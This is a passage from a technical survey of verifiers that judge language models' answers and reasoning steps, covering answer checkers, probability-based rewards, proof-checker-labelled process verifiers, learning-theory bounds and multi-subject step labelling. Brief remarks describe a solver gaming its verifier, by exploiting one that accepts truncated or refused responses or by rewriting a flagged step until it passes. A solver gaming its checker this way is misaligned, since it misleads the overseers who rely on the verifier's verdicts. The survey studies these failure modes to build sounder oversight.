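Accuracy hides a weakness in mathematics on this second set. One rule-based tool reached 79.8% accuracy but an F1 score of only 11.7. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. (ProcessBench uses the same name for a different average.) Such a gap can happen only when one verdict is rare, presumably "correct" on hard problems, so a checker can reach high accuracy by rejecting almost everything. The small xVerify model had 91.9% accuracy in mathematics, but its F1 was 80.0, down from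 93.7 on the first set. The 14-billion-parameter version did better, with an F1 of 90.2.

Liu and colleagues set out to find cases that existing checkers get wrong. They gathered over 1.3 million responses in mathematics, science, general reasoning and factual knowledge from more than 50 models. Three Qwen2.5 models judged each response, and the team discarded items as too easy if all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 judged the rest under several prompts, and items with consistent verdicts went into the training pool. Human annotators decided the items with conflicting verdicts, most of which went into a test set called VerifierBench.

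Some items fit neither "correct" nor "incorrect", such as truncated responses, endless repetition, refusals and questions with a faulty reference. Liu and colleagues labeled these "invalid", partly because a solver in training could learn to exploit a verifier that accepts them. They excluded proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with an unclear tolerance from the test set. CompassVerifier's results therefore apply to answers that a reader could mark against a key with little disagreement.

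Two additions to the training data produced most of the later improvement, together raising the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.0% to 87.5%. For the first, DeepSeek-V3 wrote equivalent versions of formulas, and a computer algebra program confirmed that they matched. For the second, experts reviewed 5,000 labelled items, grouped the reasons for wrong verdicts into more than 20 kinds, and turned each kind into a template for new examples.

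The table shows accuracy on VerifierBench, counting "invalid" as incorrect.

| Verifier | Mathematics | General reasoning | Knowledge | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 88.4 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| xVerify, 8 billion | 64.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 80.8 |
| CompassVerifier, 3 billion | 76.3 | 88.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | 85.0 |
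| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | 84.1 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.8 |

DeepSeek-V3's score is low partly because the test set consists largely of items for which it had produced contradictory outputs. CompassVerifier's lead over GPT-4.1 is better evidence, since GPT-4.1 wasn't used to choose the items, but CompassVerifier had the advantage of training on data from the same collection. Liu and colleagues also tested the models on an outside benchmark, the hard part of VerifyBench by Yan and colleagues, which is separate from the VerifyBench by Li and colleagues. The largest CompassVerifier scored 89.7% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.8%. With that benchmark's own prompt, the scores fell to 86.8% and 78.6%, and xVerify stopped giving usable verdicts.

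Every verifier in the table scored lowest on mathematics. Answers with several ordered parts were also difficult, and no rival model of similar size reached an F1 of 40 on them. These problems concern the form of the answer, so they could appear in any subject whose answers are formulas or long lists.

### Strict verifiers and lenient ones

The smallest xVerify model has now sat four different tests, and its accuracy depends heavily on which one is used.

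| Test | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Its own test set | 94.6 | 96.9 |
| Its own set of unseen datasets | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| VerifyBench (Li and colleagues) | 79.6 | 88.8 |
| VerifierBench (Liu and colleagues) | 61.7 | 79.8 |

VerifyBench tests verifiers from several teams on the same questions, though one of its makers, Wentao Zhang of Peking University, also worked on xVerify. Li and colleagues, who published it at the AAAI conference in 2026, collected 3,989 university- or competition-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the responses, averaging 4,553 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Two annotators labelled each response and a third person reviewed the labels. In all, 45% of the responses were labelled correct and the rest incorrect. The annotation rules varied by subject. In chemistry, for example, "NaCl"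 and "sodium chloride" counted as the same answer, while physics answers needed consistent units.

Each verifier received the question, the reference answer and either the extracted final answer or the whole response. Its output was limited to either 8 tokens, enough for a verdict alone, or about 4,000. The figures below are for whole responses.

| Verifier | Output limit | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: recall | Overall: accuracy | Overall: recall |
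|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 8 billion | 8 tokens | 81.6 | 55.8 | 90.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 tokens | 78.2 | 92.0 | 83.5 | 93.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,000 tokens | 77.9 | 47.5 | 82.4 | 75.9 |
| General-Verifier | 4,000 tokens | 68.8 | 88.1 | 79.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,000 tokens | 85.4 | 80.1 | 91.1 | 93.7 |

The first two rows show the trade-off that Li and colleagues emphasise between rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. In mathematics, xVerify rejected 44% of the right answers, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, rejected only 8%. Qwen2.5-7B was still less accurate because it accepted many more wrong answers. Li and colleagues suggest running a lenient general model first, then a strict specialist on the answers it accepts. This would catch more wrong answers, but the specialist's false rejections would remain because a right answer would have to pass both checks.

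A model can avoid the trade-off. Qwen3-14B, a newer general model, had slightly higher overall accuracy than any specialist in the same setting and higher recall than xVerify. Li and colleagues conclude that specialists keep an advantage in accuracy, but their figures for this setting don't support that. Size alone doesn't explain Qwen3-14B's result, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored only 84.7% overall.

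The format of the task made a large difference to general models. On the same questions and references, Qwen2.5-7B's recall in mathematics fell from 92.0% to 47.5% when it could write 4,000 tokens instead of 8, while its accuracy barely changed. It must have gone from accepting wrong answers to rejecting right ones. The Qwen3 models and General-Verifier, which write out their reasoning, gave no valid verdicts within 8 tokens. The specialists were steadier. With short outputs, the 9-billion-parameter xVerify scored 89.1% overall when it saw only the extracted answer and 91.0% when it saw the whole response. However, every verifier in the study used xVerify's own prompt, which probably helped the xVerify models. General-Verifier was at a further disadvantage because it had trained on short extracted answers.

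Accuracy also varied by subject, so one overall figure can't represent them all. The 8-billion-parameter xVerify scored about 96% in chemistry and 82% in mathematics. General-Verifier scored 94.3% in physics but 68.8% in mathematics, although it started as a mathematics model. Li and colleagues interpret such gaps as limits on generalising across domains, but the gaps don't measure transfer, because answers may be harder to compare in some subjects than in others. Measuring transfer would require training the same verifier with and without, for example, the chemistry items and testing both versions on physics.

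### Rewarding the probability of the reference

A verifier may be unnecessary if its purpose is to reward a solver during training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. The solver writes its reasoning, a program puts the reference answer where the solver's own answer would go, and the reward is the probability the solver assigns to the reference answer.

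Suppose that, after a certain reasoning trace, the solver would answer "6" in 70% of samples, and 6 is right. With a verifier, the reward is 1 in 70% of samples and 0 in the others. VeriFree gives 0.7 every time. If q is the question, z the trace, a the solver's answer and a* the reference, the average reward from exact matching is

Σ P(a | q, z) × [a = a*] = P(a* | q, z)

where the sum runs over all possible answers and the bracket is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is VeriFree's reward. The two methods therefore aim at the same target, and Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's training signal is no noisier than the verifier's. The same probability also sets how strongly each update teaches the solver to write the reference after that trace.

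VeriFree's derivation assumes that only one string counts as correct. If the reference answer is 8/5 and the solver writes "8/5" 50% of the time and "1.6" 40% of the time, a perfect verifier would give an average reward of 0.9, but VeriFree gives 0.5. Zhou and colleagues limited the problem by training only on reference answers shorter than seven tokens. Results improved slightly when they added equivalent forms of the answers to a mathematics dataset.

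They compared the method with using General-Verifier as the reward, training the same initial solvers on about 61,000 questions filtered from Ma and colleagues' data. The table gives the solvers' accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test covering 285 disciplines.

| Solver | MMLU-Pro: General-Verifier | MMLU-Pro: VeriFree | SuperGPQA: General-Verifier | SuperGPQA: VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
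| 1.7 billion | 47.0 | 46.9 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4 billion | 63.0 | 63.5 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8 billion | 65.9 | 67.2 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree was ahead in five of the six comparisons, by at most 1.3 points, and needed no second model in memory. The comparisons used one fairly small verifier and questions with very short answers, where matching a single string is least limiting. A stronger verifier might do better on longer answers, which can be worded in many ways.

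Both projects also found that training in one subject can help a solver in another. Zhou and colleagues removed all mathematics from the training data, and their solver still improved at mathematics. Ma and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter solver trained on all subjects averaged 53.9% on mathematics tests, against 48.6% for one trained on mathematics alone. A 7-billion-parameter solver did slightly worse with the mixed data. These experiments measured how well models solve problems, and improving at that does not necessarily make a model better at judging someone else's solution.

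### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Zhou and colleagues discuss a reasoning trace in which the solver subtracts 2 apples and gets 7, when the right answer is 6. Some earlier methods would still train the solver to write "6" after that trace. VeriFree gives this pairing of trace and answer little weight, because the solver is unlikely to write "6" after reasoning that ended in 7.

Suppose the problem begins with 9 apples, of which 2 are sold and 1 is eaten (the details are invented), so the correct answer is 6. One solution forgets the eaten apple and writes 9 − 2 = 7. Another makes the same mistake but also subtracts wrongly, writing 9 − 2 = 6. The second solution has more errors, but an accurate answer checker would accept it because its answer matches the reference. VeriFree would probably reward it as well, since "6" follows naturally from the last line. Letting the verifier read the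 whole response does not change this if its training labels record only whether the answer matches.

Liu and colleagues defend the focus on final answers by noting that process verifiers are resource-intensive and unstable, and have not been much better as rewards in reinforcement learning. This defense is reasonable for training a solver, which can learn from many problems even if some rewards are undeserved, but weaker for an overseer who has to rely on one particular argument. ProcessBench contains many solutions with right answers and faulty steps, and an accurate answer checker would pass them all. To catch such steps, a verifier needs training labels that mark where the reasoning went wrong.

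## Training on errors found by proof checkers

The solution containing 9 − 2 = 6 passes an answer checker, but a proof checker would reject that line. A proof checker is a program that tests whether one statement follows from others by the rules of logic. The statements must be in a formal language with an exact syntax, so it can't check an ordinary reasoning trace. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses proof checkers to produce training labels. In its method, FoVer, a language model solves problems in a formal language, a checker labels every step, and a verifier learns from the labels. The verifier then judges reasoning in ordinary English.

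### Labelling one step at a time

Suppose a problem gives three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The question is whether C follows, and a model answers yes in two steps.

1. A is true and A implies B, so B is true.
2. B is true and A implies B, so C is true.

To test a step, the checker looks for a way to make the step's premises and the negation of its conclusion all true together. If there is none, the conclusion follows from the premises and the step is valid. "A implies B" means "not A, or B", so the two tests are as follows (¬ is "not", ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or").

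Step 1: (¬A ∨ B) ∧ A ∧ ¬B

Step 2: B ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C

In the test for step 1, A must be true, so the bracket is true only if B is true, but the last term is true only if B is false. No assignment of truth values satisfies the formula, so the step is valid. The formula for step 2 is satisfied when A and B are true and C is false, so that step is invalid. C does follow from the original premises, but step 2 cites "A implies B" instead of "B implies C".

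Kamoi and colleagues ran this test with Z3, an automated solver, on problems from FLDx2, a synthetic collection of multi-step deductions. For arithmetic, they used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A language model turned school word problems into formal statements, with the conditions as premises and a candidate answer as the claim, and then wrote a proof of each claim. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, which would leave the later steps without labels. But it accepts the word "sorry" in place of a proof, so the team replaced the proof of every step except one with "sorry", ran the check, and repeated this for each step.

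| Task | Checker | Model that wrote the solutions | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | Z3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 |
| Formal logic | Z3 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 |
| Theorem proving | Isabelle | Qwen 2.5 7B | 20,000 |

Half of the steps in each row are wrong. Labelling took less than 10 minutes in total with Z3 and about 3 seconds per step with Isabelle, and neither needed a graphics processor. The older automatic method, which samples continuations from each step, typically calls a language model eight times per step.

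The labels are exact, but they only cover whether each step follows when the others are assumed to be right. A step that follows from a false line therefore counts as correct, as 60 − 18 = 42 would in Tim's cable problem. The labels also apply to the formal version of the problem, which may not match the original. In one published example, the premises add 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to a person's age, and the model has to prove that the result is 50. This makes no sense as a word problem, but the checker can still verify which steps follow from the premises.

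Kamoi and colleagues also left out logic problems whose solutions use temporary assumptions, as proofs by contradiction do. In their example, the premises are B, "B implies C" and "C implies A", and the task is to prove A. The solution derives C, contains the line "assume A", and concludes that A is true. Each line passes when checked alone, but the reasoning is circular. They suggest that future work also check the solution as a whole, which would catch the error.

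### How far the training carried over

The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as discriminative process verifiers that write "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. A step's score is the probability of "correct". The table gives AUROC on ProcessBench, calculated over the steps up to the first error in each solution.

| Problems | Llama, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
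|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.0 | 81.2 | 75.5 | 86.6 |
| MATH | 67.4 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 88.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 68.3 | 75.5 | 76.2 | 84.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 63.9 | 76.3 | 73.6 | 84.5 |
| Average | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |

Both models improved by about 10 points, and by nearly as much on olympiad problems as on school arithmetic, although the training data contained only simple logic and school-level word problems. This is good evidence of transfer from formal to informal mathematics. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the accuracy of the labels. The untrained models had instructions but no practice in giving verdicts in this format, so almost any training on step labels might have helped. Kamoi and colleagues did not test this by training on the same steps with labels from another source.

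They also tested best-of-7 selection on 12 benchmarks, using the lowest step score as the score of a solution.

| Benchmarks | Llama, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (2) | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics (4) | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Natural-language inference (2) | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| MMLU-Pro-NoMath (1) | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
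| BIG-Bench Hard (3) | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

Natural-language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. MMLU-Pro-NoMath consists of exam questions that don't involve mathematics, and the three BIG-Bench Hard tasks are puzzles about timetables, swapped objects and alphabetical order.

Llama's gain on inference is mostly due to one benchmark, HANS, which tests whether models rely on superficial patterns in the sentences. Llama's accuracy on HANS rose from 69.2% to 81.2%. Qwen already scored 84.4% on HANS and gained 1.6 points, but it lost as much on the other inference benchmark. Llama's 2-point drop on MMLU-Pro-NoMath is probably noise. Kamoi and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each large dataset, so the drop is about five questions, and Qwen's 2.4-point rise is about six.

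The results on these six less similar benchmarks give only weak support for general transfer. Llama's average gains on inference and BIG-Bench Hard were statistically significant, but none of Qwen's gains were. Two existing verifiers trained on mathematics with less exact, sampled labels also raised Llama's inference score, to 50.8 and 52.2, though FoVer raised it further. FoVer training raised the newer Qwen 3 4B's average on five benchmarks from 86.5 to 87.2. Perhaps the training teaches a model to check whether a step follows from the text, which stronger models already do. Or the seven solutions may have been too similar for a better verifier to help much.

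A Qwen-based verifier trained instead on human labels for mathematics improved significantly on MMLU-Pro-NoMath, to 62.0, but fell to 56.4 on inference and 67.1 on BIG-Bench Hard. FoVer did not lower Qwen's average score in any of the three groups.

None of the 12 benchmarks contains code, so the study gives no evidence about transfer to programs. One rival verifier was trained on mathematics and coding, but Kamoi and colleagues tested it only on the natural-language tasks. The inference benchmarks supply both the premise and the hypothesis, so they don't test claims that need outside evidence.

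Kamoi and colleagues suggest that verifiers transfer better than solvers because a verifier writes "correct" or "incorrect" whatever the language of the step. A solver trained on symbolic proofs learns to write symbols, which may be unhelpful in an English conversation. They contrast their results with earlier work in which solvers trained on formal logic transferred poorly until the researchers translated the solutions into English. Their explanation is plausible, but the two projects differ in other ways, and no experiment isolates the effect of the output's form.

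### What the second task adds and costs

To find out which training task mattered, the team trained Llama on each half of the data separately. The figures are best-of-7 accuracy.

| Training data | GSM8K | LogicNLI | HANS | Timetables | Swapped objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 39.2 | 69.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| Formal logic | 86.8 | 46.0 | 75.2 | 96.8 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
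| Theorem proving | 90.4 | 44.0 | 76.8 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 80.4 |
| Both | 88.4 | 41.2 | 81.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 80.8 |

The combination did best on the three tasks unlike the training data. On GSM8K, which is closest to the theorem-proving half, it did worse than theorem proving alone. On LogicNLI, a set of logic problems in English, it did worse than either formal logic or theorem proving alone, so training on a single domain sometimes beat the combination even outside that domain. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that someone who needs a verifier for one domain, and has training data for it, may do better to leave the other domains out.

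These differences range from about 1 to 12 questions in 250, and the test covered one base model. The combined set was also twice as large as either half, but size alone probably doesn't explain its lead on the unfamiliar tasks, because verifiers trained on random samples of 10,000 steps from the full set did about as well as those trained on all 40,000. The result suggests that mixing domains can help a shared verifier on unfamiliar tasks while making it slightly worse on familiar ones.

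### When strictness is a mistake

One published example shows the FoVer-trained Llama verifier catching an error that the untrained model missed. Sarah was at the office from 11am to 2pm, and the question asks when she could have gone to an art show. The solution concludes that 11am to 2pm is the only option that fits. The untrained model gave this step a score of 0.94, and the trained verifier gave it 0.06. The training data contained nothing about timetables, so the ability to spot the contradiction had transferred.

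A second example shows a drawback. The problem asks for the integer x for which 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9. The solution multiplies through by 315 to get 189 < 45x < 245, divides by 45, and writes 4.2 < x < 5.44. But 245/45 is 5.444..., and the verifier lowered the step's score from 1.00 to 0.68. Kamoi and colleagues call this too strict, since people often round intermediate values when the exact figure doesn't affect the result.

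The step is defensible even by the standards of proof, because x is an integer and the integers below 5.444... are exactly those below 5.44. If x could be any real number, the rounding would wrongly exclude values such as 5.442. The right verdict therefore depends on a condition stated in the problem, as it did for the line "x² = 4, so x = 2".

The verifier would still accept the step at a threshold of 0.5. The lower score matters more in best-of-7, where a solution's score is its lowest step score. A sound solution that rounds would score at most 0.68 and could lose to a faulty one whose mistake the verifier missed. Kamoi and colleagues give only this one case, so it is unknown how often formal training causes such false alarms.

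### From formal proofs to written ones

FoVer's training steps are mostly in formal notation, while the steps it has to judge are in prose. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap by having Claude models write each step of a proof twice, once as an ordinary sentence and once in the language of Lean, another proof checker. The models got no feedback from Lean, so they could not repair their mistakes. Lean checked each formal step, and the result became the label for the matching sentence. The dataset has 152,005 labelled sentences from 10,634 proofs. The team trained the verifier on the sentences from 10,264 of these proofs, without the Lean code, and held back the rest for validation and testing.

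The pairing can produce wrong labels, because Lean can correctly reject a formal step when the sentence beside it is true. In a blind audit of an early version of the data, Claude Opus 5 reviewed 47 proofs labelled incorrect and found no error in 20 of them. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct. The team then removed proofs that failed because of formal technique, such as a rewriting rule applied in the wrong direction. In the two largest classes that remained, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

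The verifiers in the table all started from Qwen3-4B, and the two trained ones received the same amount of training. Each row has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row. Lightman and colleagues released the human labels.

| Test | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (proofs from the same source) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify (hard open-ended problems) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
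| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench (specific kinds of error) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Lean labels did better on four of the five tests, but on ProcessBench they brought almost no gain. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the main reason is a difference in labelling rules. Their labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. In a longer training run, the number of flags placed before the official error rose from 158 to 379. This fits their explanation, but they did not check whether those early flags pointed at unjustified steps. ProcessBench is also closer to the human-labelled data, which consists of similar short solutions.

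FoVer's 10-point gain on the same benchmark is consistent with this result, because that gain was in AUROC and the figures here are F1 scores. A verifier that becomes better at ranking but too strict could improve its AUROC without improving its F1.

The study also helps answer whether a better solver is a better judge, a question left over from answer checking. The team trained another copy of Qwen3-4B to solve problems, and its accuracy on them rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. As a verifier, this copy was no better than the untrained model on LeanPRM-Bench and worse on the other four tests. Large general models prompted to verify still beat the small trained verifier on most of the tests. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored 86.0 on Hard2Verify and 84.7 on ProcessBench.

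*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's step-level errors differently, as rewards for training a model that writes formal proofs rather than one that verifies prose.

### What learning theory guarantees

These experiments measure transfer on particular benchmarks, but a theorem could give conditions for expecting it elsewhere. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) ask how many labelled traces a learner needs to find a reliable verifier. Their basic result assumes a fixed set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is always right. The learner sees m traces, each with its first faulty step marked, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels.

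A candidate that errs on at least a share ε of traces agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad candidate survives is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of candidates. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

With a million candidates, an error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, this gives (13.8 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 370 traces. For a neural network with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, where every possible setting of the parameters is a candidate, the formula gives about 1.8 trillion traces. Networks often learn from far fewer, so the formula's conditions are more useful than the number of traces it gives.

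The guarantee's main condition is that new traces come from the same distribution as the training traces. FoVer breaks this condition by training on formal steps and testing on English ones. Ordinary use can also break it. If the verifier flags a solver's fifth step as wrong, the solver may rewrite that step until the verifier accepts, and the guarantee does not cover the rewritten traces.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal. For most problems from the training distribution, a "trustable" verifier must reject every faulty trace, however the solver produced it. To learn such a verifier, they assume that a trusted source supplies all the correct solutions to each training problem and that the set of possible steps is finite. Every departure from a correct solution then serves as a negative example. If each problem has only a few correct solutions, the formula above still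 gives the number of training problems needed. However, the verifier may reject valid reasoning that the trusted source did not list.

Most real problems have many correct solutions, and the learner may see only one of them. The number of examples needed can then grow in proportion to |H|, the number of candidate verifiers, rather than to log |H|. The proof uses a case in which each candidate rejects a different batch of traces and only one batch is faulty. A correct trace rules out only the candidate that would have rejected it, so a million candidates can require hundreds of thousands of examples. Some classes of verifier avoid this growth, but it is unavoidable without further assumptions.

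The assumption that one candidate is always right fails for a verifier shared between domains if the labels follow conflicting standards. Even the stronger guarantee does not cover inference questions when the training problems were in logic and arithmetic.

A later paper, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. The verifier judges an arbitrary sequence of traces and, after each one, is told where the first error was. The paper counts accepted errors separately from false alarms and works out the best trade-off between them. In some cases, tolerating one more accepted error removes an arbitrarily large number of false alarms. These results cover distribution shifts that the earlier theory could not, but only while the verifier keeps receiving corrections, which an overseer would have to supply in every new domain.

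### Does VeriBound explain FoVer's transfer?

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, claim to provide the missing explanation of why training on formal proofs helps elsewhere. Their main theorem limits a verifier's error on new tasks:

test error ≤ training error + Δ + D + 2DL + c

Here Δ is the share of steps that the proof checker labels wrongly, and c is a term that shrinks with more data. L measures how sharply the verifier's score can change between similar steps. D is the total variation distance between the distributions of training and test steps, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of steps. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

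For FoVer, D is close to 1. Nearly every training step is in formal notation and no step of an English solution is, so the probability that a step is in formal notation differs by almost 1 between the two. The theorem then guarantees only that the test error is at most about 1, which is true of any verifier. The bound could be informative for two similar collections of formal proofs, but it doesn't explain transfer from formal notation to English.

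D also compares only the steps, not their labels. Suppose that training and test steps are identical, but 30% of them contain rounding that counts as an error in training and is acceptable in the test. Then D is 0, but a verifier that learned the training labels perfectly would be wrong on 30% of the test. With exact labels and plenty of data, the formula would give an error near zero. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that a step has the same correct label in both domains. That assumption fails when standards of correctness differ, so the stated conditions are not enough to prove the result.

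A second theorem gives the number of examples needed to keep the test error within a chosen margin of the training error. It applies only if the margin is larger than Δ + D + 2DL. If D is 0.10, L is 1 and the labels are perfect, the margin must exceed 30 percentage points, however many formal proofs the verifier trains on.

VeriBound's experiments raise further doubts. For D = 0.30, Rahman and Alsharari report a bound of 0.252, but their formula adds D to terms that cannot be negative, so the bound should be at least 0.30. They also credit FoVer with 40.7% on AIME, a competition benchmark, using best-of-5 selection, while FoVer's own paper reports 5.2% and 12.0% with best-of-7. A stronger model writing the solutions could explain the difference, but VeriBound doesn't name the model. Several citations are also wrong, including one that credits the FoVer paper with PAC-Bayesian theory, the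 branch of statistics behind the main theorem. The paper names no journal or conference, and it is unknown whether anyone has reviewed it.

A sound version of the bound would need another term for how often the same step gets different labels in the two domains. Annotators could measure this by labeling one set of steps twice, first under the rules of formal proof and then under those of the target domain. The share of steps whose label changed would show how much error to expect from the change of standard alone.

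## Training on many subjects labelled by a language model

Proof checkers can label steps in logic and arithmetic, but nothing similar exists for law, biology or philosophy. The easiest alternative is to train a verifier on mathematics, where human labels are plentiful, and use it in every subject. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 150 multiple-choice questions from each of 14 MMLU-Pro categories. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a vote weighted by each solution's lowest step score chose the answer.

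The strongest published verifier in the test was trained on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues released. It raised accuracy in mathematics by 4.80 points, from 62.40% with plain majority voting to 67.20%, but accuracy across the other 13 categories rose by only 0.71 points. Accuracy rose by 2.94 points in physics and 2.00 points in chemistry, which involve a lot of calculation, and by at most 0.35 points in law, philosophy and history. None of the other four mathematics verifiers gained more than 1.10 points outside mathematics.

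### Labelling 84,098 solutions

Zeng and colleagues therefore built training data in all 14 categories. They drew up to 500 questions per category from MMLU-Pro, 5,750 in all, and kept them separate from the test questions. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 solutions to each question. After the team removed solutions that were too long or had no readable answer, 84,098 remained. They then gave each solution and the correct answer to a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which identified the first bad step in 47,163 solutions and found none in the other 36,935. As in Lightman and colleagues' training, the verifier learns only from the steps up to the first bad one.

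The labeller's instructions define "bad" more broadly than "false". A step is also bad if it is irrelevant, leads to a dead end or takes a lot of effort to check, for instance because it relies on an obscure reference. The labeller could therefore mark a step in a history solution bad even though it gives the right date for a little-known treaty. An overseer might want such steps flagged, but a verifier trained on these labels learns a different standard from one trained on a proof checker's labels, which record only whether a step follows.

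### How noisy the labels are

To check the labels, Zeng and colleagues sampled 30 questions and read three solutions to each, one that the labeller had passed and two that it had flagged. They agreed with the labeller on 83% of the passed solutions and 70% of the flagged ones. Because the samples were small, the true rates could plausibly range from 66% to 93% for passed solutions and from 57% to 80% for flagged ones. They estimate that about 75% of the whole dataset is labelled correctly, which they consider comparable to Lightman and colleagues' human labels, for which they cite an informal estimate of about 80%.

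The team then repeated the check with a simpler prompt that left out the step definitions and the correct answer. Agreement fell from 83% to 7% on the solutions that the labeller had originally passed, and from 70% to 62% on those it had flagged. The 7% corresponds to 2 of 30 solutions. The team had judged 25 of those 30 to be sound, so with the simpler prompt the labeller must have wrongly flagged at least 23 of the 25.

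The team removed both aids together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered more. Showing the labeller the correct answer can also introduce errors. A labeller shown that the answer is C may pass any solution that ends in C, even if the argument is faulty. The instructions also list contradicting the correct answer as one sign of a bad step. Some of the step labels may therefore record little more than whether the final letter matched. How much that harms a verifier depends on whether it scores steps or whole answers.

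### Gains by subject

VersaPRM is a discriminative process verifier. The team started from a Llama 3.1 8B verifier that they had already trained on Lightman and colleagues' mathematics labels. The table gives the accuracy of the weighted vote over 16 solutions. The "strong mathematics verifier" is the one with the 4.80-point gain.

| Category | Majority vote | Strong mathematics verifier | Starting verifier | VersaPRM |
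|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 68.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | 60.7 | 60.5 | 66.1 |
| Physics | 58.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| Computer science | 55.8 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Health | 63.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Law | 35.9 | 36.3 | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| History | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.9 | 50.7 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 60.3 |

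VersaPRM beat every mathematics verifier in all 14 categories. Its largest gain over the starting verifier was in law, at 7 points, or about 10 questions, and its smallest was in history, at 0.8 points. History questions depend on recalled facts, and the verifier, unlike the labeller, isn't given the correct answer, so it may miss a wrong date. This can't be the whole explanation, because law questions also depend on recalled facts.

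The verifier may have learned the multiple-choice format and the style of Llama 3.1 8B's solutions, both new to it, more than it learned the subjects. The starting verifier had already trained on mathematics, yet the new data improved it by 3.5 points there, compared with an average of 2.6 points in the other categories.

### Mathematics only against a mixture of the same size

Zeng and colleagues tested this by training two more copies of the starting verifier, one on only the mathematics part of the new data and the other on a random sample of the same size from all categories. Both training sets had the same format and style of solution, so if only those mattered, the two copies should have scored about the same. The copy trained on all categories did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics.

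Mathematics supplied at most 500 questions, so a mixture of the same size could have had only a few dozen questions per category. So little data per subject still made a difference, which is good evidence that variety helps. The slight lead in mathematics is weaker evidence that other subjects transfer to it. After so much earlier training on mathematics, a few hundred more questions may have added little, whereas physics and engineering offered calculations in new settings. The experiment also doesn't measure transfer to an unseen subject, because every category in the test was in the mixture.

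VersaPRM's earlier training on mathematics did not harm its performance in other subjects. A version that started from the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model did about as well outside mathematics but worse in mathematics. Another version started from a verifier built on Qwen's specialised mathematics model and did worse than VersaPRM, which the team attributes to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge. The team also added training data containing 73,829 errors that a language model had written into correct solutions, but this did not improve results significantly.

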